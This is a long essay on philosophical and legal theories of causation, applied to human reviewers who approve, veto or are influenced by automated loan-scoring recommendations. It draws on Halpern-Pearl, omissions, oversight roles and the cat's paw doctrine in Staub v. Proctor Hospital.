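The same equations in a causal model can describe two cases that require opposite answers about causation. Suppose the system correctly recommends granting a loan. The reviewer checks the file thoroughly and would have caught a mistake if there had been one. Did her check cause the correct decision?

Let M be 1 if the system makes a mistake and K be 1 if the reviewer checks the file. The decision is correct if there is no mistake or if she checks, so its equation is max(1 − M, K). Here the system made no mistake and she checked, so both terms are 1. This is the equation for the two fraud findings, with "the system made no mistake" in place of "the system found fraud". Under the original definition, each fraud finding was a cause, so her check is also a cause of the correct decision. Under the modified definition, her check is part of a cause. But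 she didn't prevent an error, because the system hadn't made one. A lender that reasoned this way could report every correct recommendation as an error that its reviewers had prevented.

Philosophers call this bogus prevention. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that equations alone cannot determine what caused an outcome, and adds information about what is normal. In later versions of this approach, an imagined situation can be used to identify a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

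The two fraud findings still count as causes because the situation we have to imagine, in which neither the system nor the reviewer finds fraud, is normal. For the unnecessary check, we have to imagine that the system makes a mistake and the reviewer does not look. If mistakes and skipped checks are abnormal at this lender, her check does not count as a cause.

Whether the check counts as a cause then depends partly on the lender. If the lender's system often errs and its reviewers rarely look, the imagined situation is normal there, and the check counts as a cause even when the system was right. Andreas and Günther raise a related doubt about the coffee example. Halpern holds that the world with poison and no antidote can't be ranked against the actual world for normality. Andreas and Günther ask why the two worlds aren't equally normal, which would make the antidote a cause again.

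The repair also helps with the railway switch. The argument for causation there requires us to imagine that the engineer leaves the switch alone and the train somehow takes neither track. If situations that break the equations are less normal than reality, we can dismiss this one. But Andreas and Günther point out that the modified definition relies on the same kind of situation to explain preemption. To show that the reviewer caused the refusal despite her waiting colleague, we imagined that she did not refuse and that the colleague, who always follows the system, did nothing. If we dismiss that situation too, the modified definition can no longer explain preemption. The 2005 definition still can, because it lets us imagine instead that the system made no recommendation.

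### Suspending judgement

Andreas and Günther see a general fault in holding facts fixed. It works for preemption and fails for switches because, in both cases, it allows combinations of events that could not occur together. They think philosophers have repaired the counterfactual idea so often that little of it remains.

*From Reasons to Causes*, by Andreas and Günther, offers an alternative to asking what would have happened without the cause. They call it epochetic, from the Greek word for suspending judgement. We first suspend judgement on whether the possible cause and the effect occurred, and set aside any other facts that would settle whether the effect occurred. We then suppose that the possible cause occurred. If we can infer the effect from it, along a path of events that actually happened, it counts as a cause.

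In the case with two fraud findings, we first set aside what the system and the reviewer each found. If we then suppose that the reviewer found fraud, the refusal follows, so her finding is a full cause. The system's finding is also a full cause, by the same reasoning.

The case of the reviewer with a waiting colleague requires one more step. As long as we know the system recommended refusal, we know the lender will refuse whatever she does, so we have to set the recommendation aside too. If we then suppose that she refused the loan on her own authority, the lender's refusal follows, and she is a cause. If we suppose instead that she rejected the recommendation, nothing follows about the lender's decision, because we no longer know what the colleague would have been told to do. The reviewer who tried to grant the loan is therefore not a cause of its refusal, which is surely right.

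In the timeout design, neither a click nor an expired timer leads to a refusal unless the system has recommended one. So if the reviewer's only alternative to approving the recommendation was to stay silent, her approval does not allow us to infer the refusal, and on this account it is not a cause. The same would apply to the reviewer with a waiting colleague if she could only pass on the system's recommendations and had no authority to refuse loans herself. Whether a reviewer's approval is a cause therefore depends on her authority as well as her place in the queue.

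The account also handles trumping without extra variables. The reviewer's instruction is enough by itself for the refusal, but the system's instruction leads to a refusal only if she gives none, and she gave one. Definitions that use only an equation's values cannot distinguish this case from overdetermination, because the values are the same in both. Halpern and Pearl need to add a variable for whether the lower-ranking instruction takes effect.

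Andreas and Günther test their theory against common-sense verdicts on a set of philosophers' examples, so a reader who does not share those verdicts has less reason to accept it. Suspending judgement also does not resolve bogus prevention by itself. If we set aside whether the system made a mistake and suppose that the reviewer checked the file, a correct decision follows. We would need something more to distinguish her from a genuine cause, such as a distinction between events and absences.

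### Which verdicts survive

The table gives each theory's answer to whether the reviewer caused the refusal. The answers assume that each variable has two values and that, where there are two routes to a refusal, each route has its own variable. "Part" means she is part of a cause. In the timeout column, her only alternative is silence.

| Theory | Both find fraud | She refuses, colleague waits | Her order wins the race | Her order outranks the system's | She approves before a timeout | She rejects, colleague refuses |
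|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Lewis's chains (1973) | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lewis's influence (2000) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Halpern and Pearl, original | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Halpern, modified | part | yes | yes | part | yes | yes |
| NESS | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Andreas and Günther | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

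In the trumping column, the outranked system is also a cause under the original Halpern-Pearl definition and the NESS test, and it is part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Adding normality would change some of the Halpern-Pearl results.

Under every alternative to the but-for test, a reviewer who refuses a loan causes the refusal even if a colleague was waiting to refuse it. "Somebody else would have refused it anyway" is therefore a weak argument that she did not cause it. Under the theories in the table, her approval is also a cause at an ordinary gate, where it passes the but-for test. Halpern proves that any but-for cause is a cause under all the Halpern-Pearl definitions, and Beckers proves the same for NESS.

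The main disagreement is in the last two columns, where the reviewer affects only the route by which a refusal reaches the applicant. Under most of the theories, the reviewer still causes the refusal. The but-for test and Andreas and Günther's theory imply the opposite, which is the better answer because otherwise a reviewer could cause a refusal by trying to prevent it. Kistler (2025) concludes in *Metaphysics of Causation* that none of the main approaches fully explains causation in other terms, so a regulator cannot expect to find one philosophical definition that decides every such case.

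None of the calculations about refusals used F, the variable for whether the applicant's file supports a refusal. If a script replaced the reviewer, had her authority and refused whenever the system recommended refusal, every "yes" in the second column would stay a "yes".

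## Does a reviewer who could have stopped a decision, and did not, cause it?

Suppose a reviewer can veto a recommended refusal before a deadline but does nothing, and the refusal goes out. If she had vetoed it, V would have been 1 and D = S × (1 − V) would have been 0, so her inaction is a but-for cause of the refusal.

Philosophers call the reviewer's silence an omission, something that did not happen or that someone did not do. People often speak of omissions as causes, as when they blame a plant's death on the gardener who didn't water it. But it is hard to see what connects her silence to the refusal, and many other people also did nothing to stop it.

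### What connects silence to a refusal?

Some philosophers think that a physical process must link a cause to its effect. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe defines a causal process as the path of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. Objects interact causally when their paths cross and they exchange some of that quantity. A thrown rock breaks a window by transferring momentum to it, whereas not throwing a rock transfers nothing. During the veto window, signals travel from the scoring system to the server that sends the letters, but none come from the reviewer, so her silence is not a cause under Dowe's theory.

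On Dowe's account, a reviewer's failure to stop a decision is a quasi-cause of the decision rather than a cause. An omission quasi-causes an event if something else caused the event and the omitted act would have prevented it by interfering with that cause. If a reviewer could have vetoed an automated refusal but did not, the automatic process caused the refusal, and a veto would have interrupted that process.

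Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that there are two kinds of causation: dependence, which the but-for test detects, and production. In production, one event helps to generate another through an unbroken sequence of events. The reviewer who refused a loan while a colleague waited to do the same produced the refusal, although it did not depend on her. When a reviewer lets the window for vetoing a refusal expire, the refusal depends on her, but she does not produce it.

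Hall also argues that dependence is what matters when someone makes a choice. Suppose a weak player's team is certain to win if he stays on the bench and likely to lose if he plays. He can help to produce a win only by playing, but if he only wants the team to win, he should stay on the bench. Likewise, a reviewer deciding whether to use her veto needs to know whether the refusal will go out if she does nothing, not whether her silence would "produce" it.

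Two cases in Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* support the same conclusion. In one, pressing a lever sets off a weapon that kills civilians. In the other, the weapon goes off unless someone presses the lever. Bernstein sees no causal, explanatory or moral difference between pressing the lever in the first case and not pressing it in the second. Similarly, a reviewer might know that a file does not support refusal but want the applicant refused anyway. In a gate, where the refusal needs her approval, she clicks "approve". In a veto window, where the refusal takes effect unless she stops it, she waits. If only production counted as causation, the lender could stop her from being a cause of the refusal by changing the default in its software.

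Dowe could accept most of this. He thinks the distinction between causes and quasi-causes matters only in metaphysics, and that quasi-causation arguably tracks moral responsibility just as causation does. He also points out that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Holding someone's head under water kills her by keeping oxygen from her, so it counts as quasi-causation even though it looks like ordinary causation.

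### Preventing a veto

In Hall's main example of dependence without production, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs the target. This is double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no process connects the two. Suzy is hundreds of miles away from the fight and never notices it.

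A withheld veto is simpler than double prevention, because the reviewer only fails to prevent the refusal. Double prevention occurs when something stops her from vetoing. Suppose she is about to open a file that would have led her to veto the refusal, but her manager calls her into a meeting until the deadline has passed. The manager's role is then the same as Billy's, because the manager has prevented a veto that would have prevented the refusal.

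Approval at a gate may also work by double prevention. Pulling a gun's trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring. The lender's software might prepare each refusal letter and hold it until the reviewer clicks, so that her click only removes the hold. Hall considers a device that fires only when it receives two signals, like the gate's D = S × H. Both signals seem from outside to produce the firing, but inside the device one may only switch off something that was blocking the other. Hall concludes that either description can be correct, depending on how closely we look. A rule based on production might therefore require a regulator to read the lender's code before deciding whether a click caused a refusal.

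Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, tries to separate the cases that are causation from those that are not. On this account, removing something that is already holding a process back is causation, but preventing something that would later have held it back is not. The click that releases a held letter is therefore a cause, but the manager's meeting is not. If the reviewer had already put the refusal on hold, the manager would have caused the refusal by cancelling the hold.

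Skow's distinction fits many people's reactions to the gun and bomber examples. It also blocks Hall's argument that double prevention would require action at a distance, because whatever holds a process back must be in contact with it. The distinction suits oversight less well, because a lender that keeps its reviewers too busy to veto anything can harm applicants as much as one that cancels their vetoes. In both cases, the refusals depend on what the lender did.

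### Everyone else who did nothing

If dependence is enough, far too many omissions are causes. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so her failure to water it passes the but-for test, as the gardener's does. Bernstein calls this the problem of profligate omissions. At the lender, a programmer with access to the mail server, the chief executive, or a burglar who cut the power could also have stopped the letter. If each of them has a variable like the reviewer's V, changing any one of those variables from 0 to 1 prevents the refusal.

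The test can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose the lender stops a refusal only if two reviewers both object, so that D = S × (1 − V₁ × V₂). If both stay silent, changing V₁ or V₂ alone leaves D at 1, so neither reviewer's silence passes the test. This is overdetermination again, but with omissions instead of findings of fraud.

The usual way to exclude the Queen as a cause is to appeal to norms. Beebee (2004) formulates, but goes on to reject, a definition on which an absence causes an event if the event would not have happened without the absence, and the absence is abnormal or violates a moral, legal or other norm. If Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, then stops, and they die, her omission counts as a cause on this definition because it is abnormal for her. A man who ignores his dog's eye disease also counts as a cause of its blindness, even if he has always neglected the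 dog, because he had a duty to look after it.

On this definition, the reviewer's silence causes a wrong refusal because she, unlike the burglar, has a duty to stop wrong refusals. The definition has to include duty because, if reviewers at this lender almost never veto anything, her silence is statistically normal, and a filter based only on what usually happens would rule it out as a cause.

Whether a reviewer's failure to stop a decision counts as a cause also depends on what she could have known. In another of Beebee's examples, people count a drug company's failure to warn of a side effect as a cause of the injuries only if the company knew of the risk or should have known. A reviewer whose screen hides the relevant part of the file resembles a company that could not have known of the risk.

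Criminal law uses duties in a similar way. Babcock, in a law review article on omissions, lists duties that arise from relationships, from voluntarily taking on someone's care and from creating a danger. A reviewer who accepts the job has voluntarily taken on a task, and a lender that installs a faulty system has created a danger, so the duty of one need not cancel the duty of the other. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines a similar view held by the legal scholar Andrew Simester, who thinks an omission can cause an outcome, but that one person's failure to prevent it cannot relieve another person of causal responsibility. If he is right, the lender cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that its reviewer should have stopped the refusal. Stark replies that Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should call omissions causes, when it could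 treat them as a separate ground of responsibility.

Beebee objects that causation should not depend on norms, because norms depend on people. If it did, two people who disagreed about what a drug company should have foreseen would also have to disagree about what caused the injuries. She concludes that absences can explain events but never cause them. She can still say that the plants died *because* nobody watered them, since an explanation can include what was missing from the causal history.

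Another filter, a version of which Bernstein has proposed, counts an omission as a cause only if the omitted act could easily have happened. This would exclude the Queen without mentioning duties, but Beebee objects that nobody can say where to set the threshold for "easily". She also thinks it goes against common sense that people could escape causal responsibility by being negligent enough. This second objection is especially serious for reviewers, because a veto may be a remote possibility after years of rubber-stamping, and the filter would then imply that the worst reviewers cause the fewest refusals.

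Norms can also exclude too much. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, points out that a revolver fires because a catch stops blocking the hammer, as it should when someone pulls the trigger. The lender's software may work in a similar way. At the deadline, it checks for a veto and sends the letter if it finds none. The missing veto is also normal, but it is still a step in how the letter went out. Norms are better for identifying who should answer for a refusal than for describing how it happened.

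### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux formally define the two roles, gate and switch, that a person can have in a decision process:

- She is *in the loop* if the process cannot effectively generate a decision without her contribution.
- She is *on the loop* if the process generates decisions by default, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override them.

"By default" means nobody outside the process intervenes. The reviewer at a gate is in the loop, and the reviewer with a veto window is on the loop. The reviewer with a veto window can affect a particular refusal only if she intervenes before it takes effect. A reviewer who audits last month's refusals or sets limits in advance is also on the loop, but she influences the process rather than the single decision.

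Baum and Laux then consider a person on the loop who watches and deliberately leaves the output alone. This "watchful non-intervention", they write, "makes no causal difference to the token output", meaning the particular decision. Whether they are right depends on the comparison:

- If she had been absent, V would still have been 0 and the refusal would still have gone out. Her watching, rather than being absent, made no difference.
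- If she had vetoed, V would have been 1 and there would have been no refusal. Her staying silent, rather than vetoing, made all the difference.

Their definition of the default compares what happened with what would have happened if the reviewer had been absent. That comparison can show what the lender gained that day by having a reviewer, but not what followed from her choice not to veto.

Baum and Laux also hold that when a person on the loop intervenes and changes the decision, she is causally necessary for the outcome. That is true because a refusal follows if she stays silent but not if she vetoes it. But the same two facts show that the refusal depended on her silence when she did not intervene. Baum and Laux could try to treat vetoes and silence differently by requiring a cause to produce its effect, but then a veto would not be a cause either, because it prevents a refusal, and Dowe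 classes prevention, like omission, as quasi-causation.

### A vigilant reviewer and a sleeping one

Suppose two reviewers have a veto window for the same application, and the file supports refusal (F = 1). One reads the file, agrees with the system and does nothing. The other is asleep at her desk. Both are silent, and the lender refuses the loan in both cases. Their equations differ:

- Vigilant reviewer: V = S × (1 − F)
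- Sleeping reviewer: V = 0

Putting these into D = S × (1 − V) gives D = S × F with the vigilant reviewer and D = S with the sleeping one. The outcomes would differ only if the file did not support the recommendation, as with the careful reviewer and the rubber-stamper at the gate. Baum and Laux deny that watchful non-intervention makes a causal difference, but they recognise that it certifies the output and ensures that a defective one would have been prevented.

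The sleeping reviewer does not read the file and does not veto the refusal. The table shows which of these two omissions meet the two conditions in Beebee's definition, assuming she would have acted on what she read.

| Sleeping reviewer's omission | Does the refusal depend on it? | Does it breach her duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Not vetoing, file supports refusal | yes | no |
| Not reading, file supports refusal | no | yes |
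| Not vetoing, file does not support it | yes | yes |
| Not reading, file does not support it | yes | yes |

When the file supports refusal, neither of the sleeper's omissions meets both conditions. The vigilant reviewer's silence doesn't either, because she had no duty to veto a correct refusal. Under the definition, then, the sleeper is rightly to blame for wrong refusals, but when the refusal is right, the definition doesn't distinguish her from her vigilant colleague. An applicant needs that distinction to know whether a person was really involved in his case.

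In Harry Frankfurt's account of guidance, a person can guide something without intervening in it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance if he is prepared to intervene and can do so more or less effectively. If he were asleep, the car might follow the same path without his guidance.

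The vigilant reviewer guides the refusal in this sense, as long as she has enough time and information to use her veto well. She does not have enough time if a hundred deadlines expire every minute. Frankfurt was explaining what makes a movement someone's action, and he denied that this depends on what caused the movement. His example therefore supports the claim that the vigilant reviewer controlled the refusal, but it does not show that her watching caused it.

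### Is oversight always corrective?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They conclude that an overseer is "on the loop", meaning that in that role the person corrects the process but is not a necessary part of it. Someone who must click "approve" every time, but never exercises judgement, is in the loop without overseeing anything. They therefore think the "effective" oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act may protect people better than a rule that merely puts a human in the process.

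A gate does not guarantee oversight, but a careful reviewer at a gate can provide it. With her there, D = S × F, as with the vigilant reviewer who has a veto, and the definition of an overseer does not exclude her.

Baum and Laux would say the reviewer has two roles, in the loop when she approves and on the loop when she checks. But at a gate, she does both by choosing whether to click, so separating the roles adds little to the causal description. Their stronger, practical reason for separating them is that a person who has to act for the process to work may lose the critical distance needed to check it. Where nobody else can do the checking, they suggest adding an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions.

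## Whose decision is it when the system has shaped the reviewer's judgement?

A recommendation can cause a refusal by persuading the reviewer. She sees the score, comes to believe the applicant won't repay, and refuses the loan herself. To isolate this route, suppose a lender leaves the decision entirely to its reviewers and shows them the system's recommendation only as advice. Let B be 1 if the reviewer believes the applicant won't repay, so that D = B. As before, S is 1 if the system recommends refusal and F is 1 if the file supports it.

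### Identical signatures

Ruth reads the file and judges by what she finds, so for her B = F. Nadia follows the score, so for her B = S. On one application, S and F are both 1, so either reviewer would refuse it and sign the same form. If we set S to 0, Ruth still refuses, because D = F = 1, but Nadia doesn't. The score is therefore a but-for cause of Nadia's refusal but not of Ruth's.

But S = 0 could mean that the screen is blank or that it shows a recommendation to grant the loan. Joan finds the same file less clear-cut than Ruth does. She would refuse the loan on her own reading, but a favourable score would reassure her.

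| Reviewer | Screen recommends refusing | Blank screen | Screen recommends granting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Joan | refuses | refuses | grants |
| Nadia | refuses | grants | grants |

The right comparison depends on the applicant's complaint. If he suspects that no human considered his case, we should compare the decision with what the reviewer would have done without seeing a score, and Joan would still have refused him. If he thinks his score was wrong, the comparison is with what she would have done given the correct score. Where the correct score was favourable, the error caused Joan's refusal as much as it would have caused Nadia's.

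The lender could tell Nadia from the other two by making reviewers write down a decision before the score appears. Ruth and Joan would both write "refuse", so the lender would have to show reviewers different scores for the same file to tell them apart.

### Does causation pass along the chain?

In Nadia's case, the score caused the belief and the belief caused the refusal. Inferring from this that the score caused the refusal relies on transitivity, the principle that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. Lewis built transitivity into his theory of causal chains, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two well-known counterexamples.

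In Ned Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the duck, and the duck caused him to keep walking, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking. An override can have the same structure. Suppose a different lender automatically refuses whenever the system recommends refusal, and sends only recommendations to grant to a reviewer. The system recommends granting a loan to an applicant with a terrible file, and the reviewer overrides it. Let G be 1 if the system recommends granting the loan and O be 1 if she overrides:

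- O = G, because she would override any recommendation to grant this loan
- D = max(1 − G, O)

Here G, O and D are all 1. The override depends on the recommendation, and if we hold G at 1, the refusal depends on the override. But setting G to 0 gives D = max(1, 0) = 1, so the applicant would have been refused either way. Few people would say he was refused *because* the system recommended granting him the loan.

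Douglas Ehring gives the other counterexample. Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame but not the ignition, since a yellow flame would have done the same. Ruth's refusal might be like this. Suppose she was fairly sure after reading the file, and the score then made her certain. The score changed her belief and her belief led to the refusal, but she was already sure enough to refuse.

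L. A. Paul answers that the salts affected the flame's colour, but the flame's contact with the material caused the ignition, so what the salts caused is not what caused the ignition. Maslen makes a similar point by comparing each cause and effect with a specific alternative. In Ruth's case, the score made her certain rather than fairly sure, but the refusal depended on her believing rather than not believing.

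According to the encyclopedia, the boulder example can't be handled this way. Lewis accepted the odd result. He thought we resist it because boulders generally stop hikers, and that this is irrelevant to what this boulder did. Halpern and Pearl conclude instead that causation is not always transitive. According to Hitchcock (2001), such examples have no "active route" from cause to effect, which is roughly a path along which the effect still depends on the cause when we hold everything off the path as it was.

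*Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (2022) shows that the inference is safe for two but-for links in a row if the middle variable lies on every path from the first to the last, and if changing the first can give the middle one any of its possible values. Nadia's belief meets both conditions. The overridden recommendation fails the first because G also affects D directly, and Ruth's growing certainty fails the second because no score would have made her think that the applicant would repay.

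An applicant therefore can't establish that the score caused his refusal just by showing that the reviewer saw it and that it affected her opinion. He normally needs to show that the decision would have been different with another score or no score. The exception is when the reviewer would have refused on the score alone or on the file alone. Her refusal is then overdetermined, and most theories count the score as a cause of it, or at least as part of a cause.

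### Free, deliberate and informed

Even if the score changed the decision, a lawyer might argue that the reviewer's own act replaced the score as the legal cause. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. Under the usual test, from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) traces this test through recent criminal cases. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords relied on the test in deciding that a man who supplied heroin had not caused the death of the person who chose to inject it.

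Suppose a reviewer has thirty seconds per file and one number on her screen. She probably acts freely by the courts' undemanding standard, since they treated a drug user craving his next fix as free in *Kennedy*. Glanville Williams defended the doctrine but made an exception for people under pressure from the first person's conduct, and a thirty-second target may be that kind of pressure.

The reviewer acts deliberately in the sense that she means to click, but she hasn't deliberated about the applicant. In *Wallace*, by contrast, a man left in constant pain by an acid attack asked Belgian doctors for euthanasia, and his choice looked deliberate because they assessed his competence and made him wait. Even so, the Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that the attacker had caused his death, although the jury did not convict her of murder.

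The reviewer most clearly fails the "informed" condition, because she doesn't know what went into the score or whether it is right. The courts have found people uninformed on weaker grounds. In *Field*, a man encouraged his victim to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping the victim would die. The victim knew exactly what he was drinking, but the Court of Appeal accepted that his decision was not informed because he didn't know the man's purpose. *Novus Actus and Beyond* criticises this reasoning, though not the conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, criminal courts treat a deceived person as an "innocent agent" and hold the deceiver directly responsible. A reviewer given a wrong score is in a similar position, except that she can be misled without anyone lying to her.

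A careful reviewer may meet all three conditions and still not fit Hart and Honoré's full formula, which concerns someone who exploits a situation that another person created and is *not* acting in concert with that person. The reviewer works for the lender that installed the system, and she is doing the job the lender gave her. The formula would apply more naturally between the lender and an outside company that sold it the scores.

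The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the test. He held that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. Lenders show reviewers a score because they expect it to influence them, so a reviewer who accepts a recommendation would rarely break that connection. Feinberg also asked how strong a stimulus the second person needed. If a reviewer was about to refuse an applicant and the score was only the final prompt, the refusal is mostly her own. If the score made her refuse someone she would otherwise have approved, the refusal is also attributable to the lender's system. *Novus Actus and Beyond* adds that the weakness of the stimulus does not excuse someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness, such as a lender that relies on its reviewers' reluctance to disagree.

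Feinberg's view explains more of the cases. Courts often hold an attacker responsible for a death even when a doctor's negligent treatment was the most immediate cause, and the doctor may be liable too. The encyclopedia entry also questions the assumption that one person's contribution must displace another's. If A pays B to kill someone, B's contribution to the death seems the same as if A did not exist, and A still contributes even though B pulled the trigger. The entry also suggests that people bear more risk for what others do when they give them a reason to do it than when they give them only an opportunity. A bad score gives the reviewer a reason to refuse a loan, not just the opportunity her login provides.

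### The cat's paw

American lawyers call an employment dispute a "cat's paw" case when an unbiased official makes the decision but is influenced by someone who is biased. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws and the monkey takes the chestnuts. The leading ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

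Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, and her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, resented the time he spent on military duty. Mulally asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The warning required him to report to her or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients.

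In April Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub says he had left a voicemail. Buck, who had also heard a co-worker's complaint about Staub's availability, read his personnel file and fired him for ignoring the warning. Staub protested that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, but Buck stood by her decision without asking Mulally about this.

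Nobody argued that Buck was hostile to reservists, but a jury still found for Staub and awarded him $57,640. The appeals court reversed. It held that the employer was liable only if a biased supervisor had "singular influence" over the decision-maker, amounting to blind reliance. Buck had looked into the matter herself, and although she hadn't been very thorough, the court thought she had done enough to show that she hadn't relied blindly on the supervisor.

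All eight justices who heard the case disagreed, as SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* records, though two did so for different reasons. The majority held that the employer is liable if three things are true:

- Hostility to military service motivated something the supervisor did.
- The supervisor intended it to lead to a dismissal or another adverse employment action.
- It was a proximate cause of that action, meaning that the link was not too remote or accidental.

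Buck's use of her own judgement did not stop the supervisors' conduct from being a proximate cause of the firing. Her judgement was a proximate cause too, but the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that injuries commonly have several. Her judgement would have replaced the supervisors' conduct as the cause only if it had been independent in origin and unforeseeable. If a reviewer's use of judgement were enough, an employer could avoid liability for its supervisors' bias just by having a separate official read the file before firing anyone.

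The hospital argued that an independent investigation, at least, should clear the employer, but the majority refused to make that a general rule. If the investigation leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report, the employer is not liable. But the report may still be a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was fully justified apart from it. An investigator who relies on facts supplied by the biased supervisor has in effect let him do part of the investigating. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a score against a summary produced by the same system has in effect let the system do part of the review.

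Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, wanted a narrower rule. He agreed that if an official merely rubber-stamps a recommendation, the employer has really delegated the decision to whoever made it. But he would have cleared an employer whose official, once warned of possible bias, investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to doubt the report. He observed that a judge who believes a witness does not delegate the judgment to the witness. The majority replied that a witness plays no part in the events in dispute, whereas Mulally, Korenchuk and Buck had all acted for the hospital.

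The statute also divides the burden of proof. Staub had to show that hostility to his service was "a motivating factor". The hospital could then escape liability by proving that it would have fired him anyway. If a similar rule applied to biased loan scores, the lender would have to prove that its reviewer was like Ruth, rather than the applicant having to prove that she was like Nadia.

Later courts have adapted the doctrine to other statutes and to biased co-workers. In *Sims v. MVM* (2013), a federal appeals court required an employee alleging age discrimination to show that the supervisor's bias was a but-for cause of his dismissal, because the statute requires it. *Staub* left open whether an employer could be liable for a biased co-worker's influence on its decision. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), another appeals court held that it could, if it was negligent in relying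 on the co-worker. Vasquez alleged that a colleague she had accused of harassment had shown their employer doctored messages, and that the employer fired her after refusing to look at her phone. Employers still win some cases, as the title of SHRM's *No 'Cat's Paw' Liability if Decision-Makers Conducted Their Own Investigations* indicates.

### From biased supervisors to biased software

Only part of *Staub* applies to an algorithm. A scoring system has no hostility to reservists and does not intend to get anyone fired, so the first two conditions are not met unless a person behind the system had those motives. But the reasoning about causation does not depend on motive. If Buck's judgement did not cut off the effect of Korenchuk's report, it is hard to see why it would have cut off the effect of a score.

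*Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent American case on hiring software, rests on a different theory. Job applicants claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them, and the court has let claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, as Business Law Today reports in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses that ruling and a May 2025 order that preliminarily certified the case as a collective action. The judge wrote, as AI Standard of Care quotes, that Workday's role was "no less significant because it allegedly happens through artificial intelligence". On this theory the vendor takes part in the hiring itself. The applicants therefore need not show that it misled a human decision-maker, and there is none to mislead if software rejects a candidate before anybody looks at the application.

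Applicants can also avoid the problem of motive by claiming disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, considers this doctrine indispensable for claims about AI but warns that opaque algorithms make causation hard to establish. A cat's paw claim about a score would face the same difficulty, and it would also be hard to find out what the reviewer would have done without the score.

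### Judgements that depend on the system

Nadia relied on the score, but she could have read the file and made up her own mind. Baum and Laux call a person's judgement *complementary* to the system's if she could in principle have reached it independently. They call it *hybrid* if the system's representations partly make up what she perceives or how she reasons, so that her judgement could not have had the same content without them.

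In their example of a complementary judgement, a judge weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. In their example of a hybrid judgement, a surgeon's view of the patient includes computer-generated tissue boundaries and risk zones that would otherwise be invisible. The two kinds of judgement differ in degree, and a reviewer can make either kind, whether at a gate or in a veto window.

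The test depends on what a reviewer *could* have concluded without the system, whereas the but-for test depends on what she *would* have concluded. Nadia's judgement counts as complementary because she could have reached it from the file, yet she would not have refused without the score. If a rule required only the ability to judge independently, a reviewer could satisfy it without ever using that ability.

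A system can also shape a decision when its current score makes no difference. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its models have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She draws on what she learned from it even when she overrides it. Suppose Ruth has used the lender's system for ten years and has come to distrust the same postcodes that it marks down. She would still refuse the applicant if today's score were hidden, so that score seems irrelevant, but the system's past scores may be why she reads the file as she does. Hiding one score cannot reveal this influence. The lender would need to compare her with an equally experienced reviewer who had never used the system.

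Baum and Laux think effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system, and they worry that hybrid judgement erodes that independence. A hybrid judgement doesn't therefore belong to the machine. The surgeon still decides where to cut, but a surgeon whose judgement is formed through the display is poorly placed to notice if it puts a boundary in the wrong place.

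## How much of a decision is due to the reviewer?

When a refusal needs a reviewer's approval to take effect, a reviewer who reads every file and one who approves whatever the system recommends both cause the refusals they approve. If causation is all or nothing, it doesn't distinguish between these two reviewers. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a person contributed to a decision, usually as a number between 0 and 1.

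### How close was her vote to deciding it?

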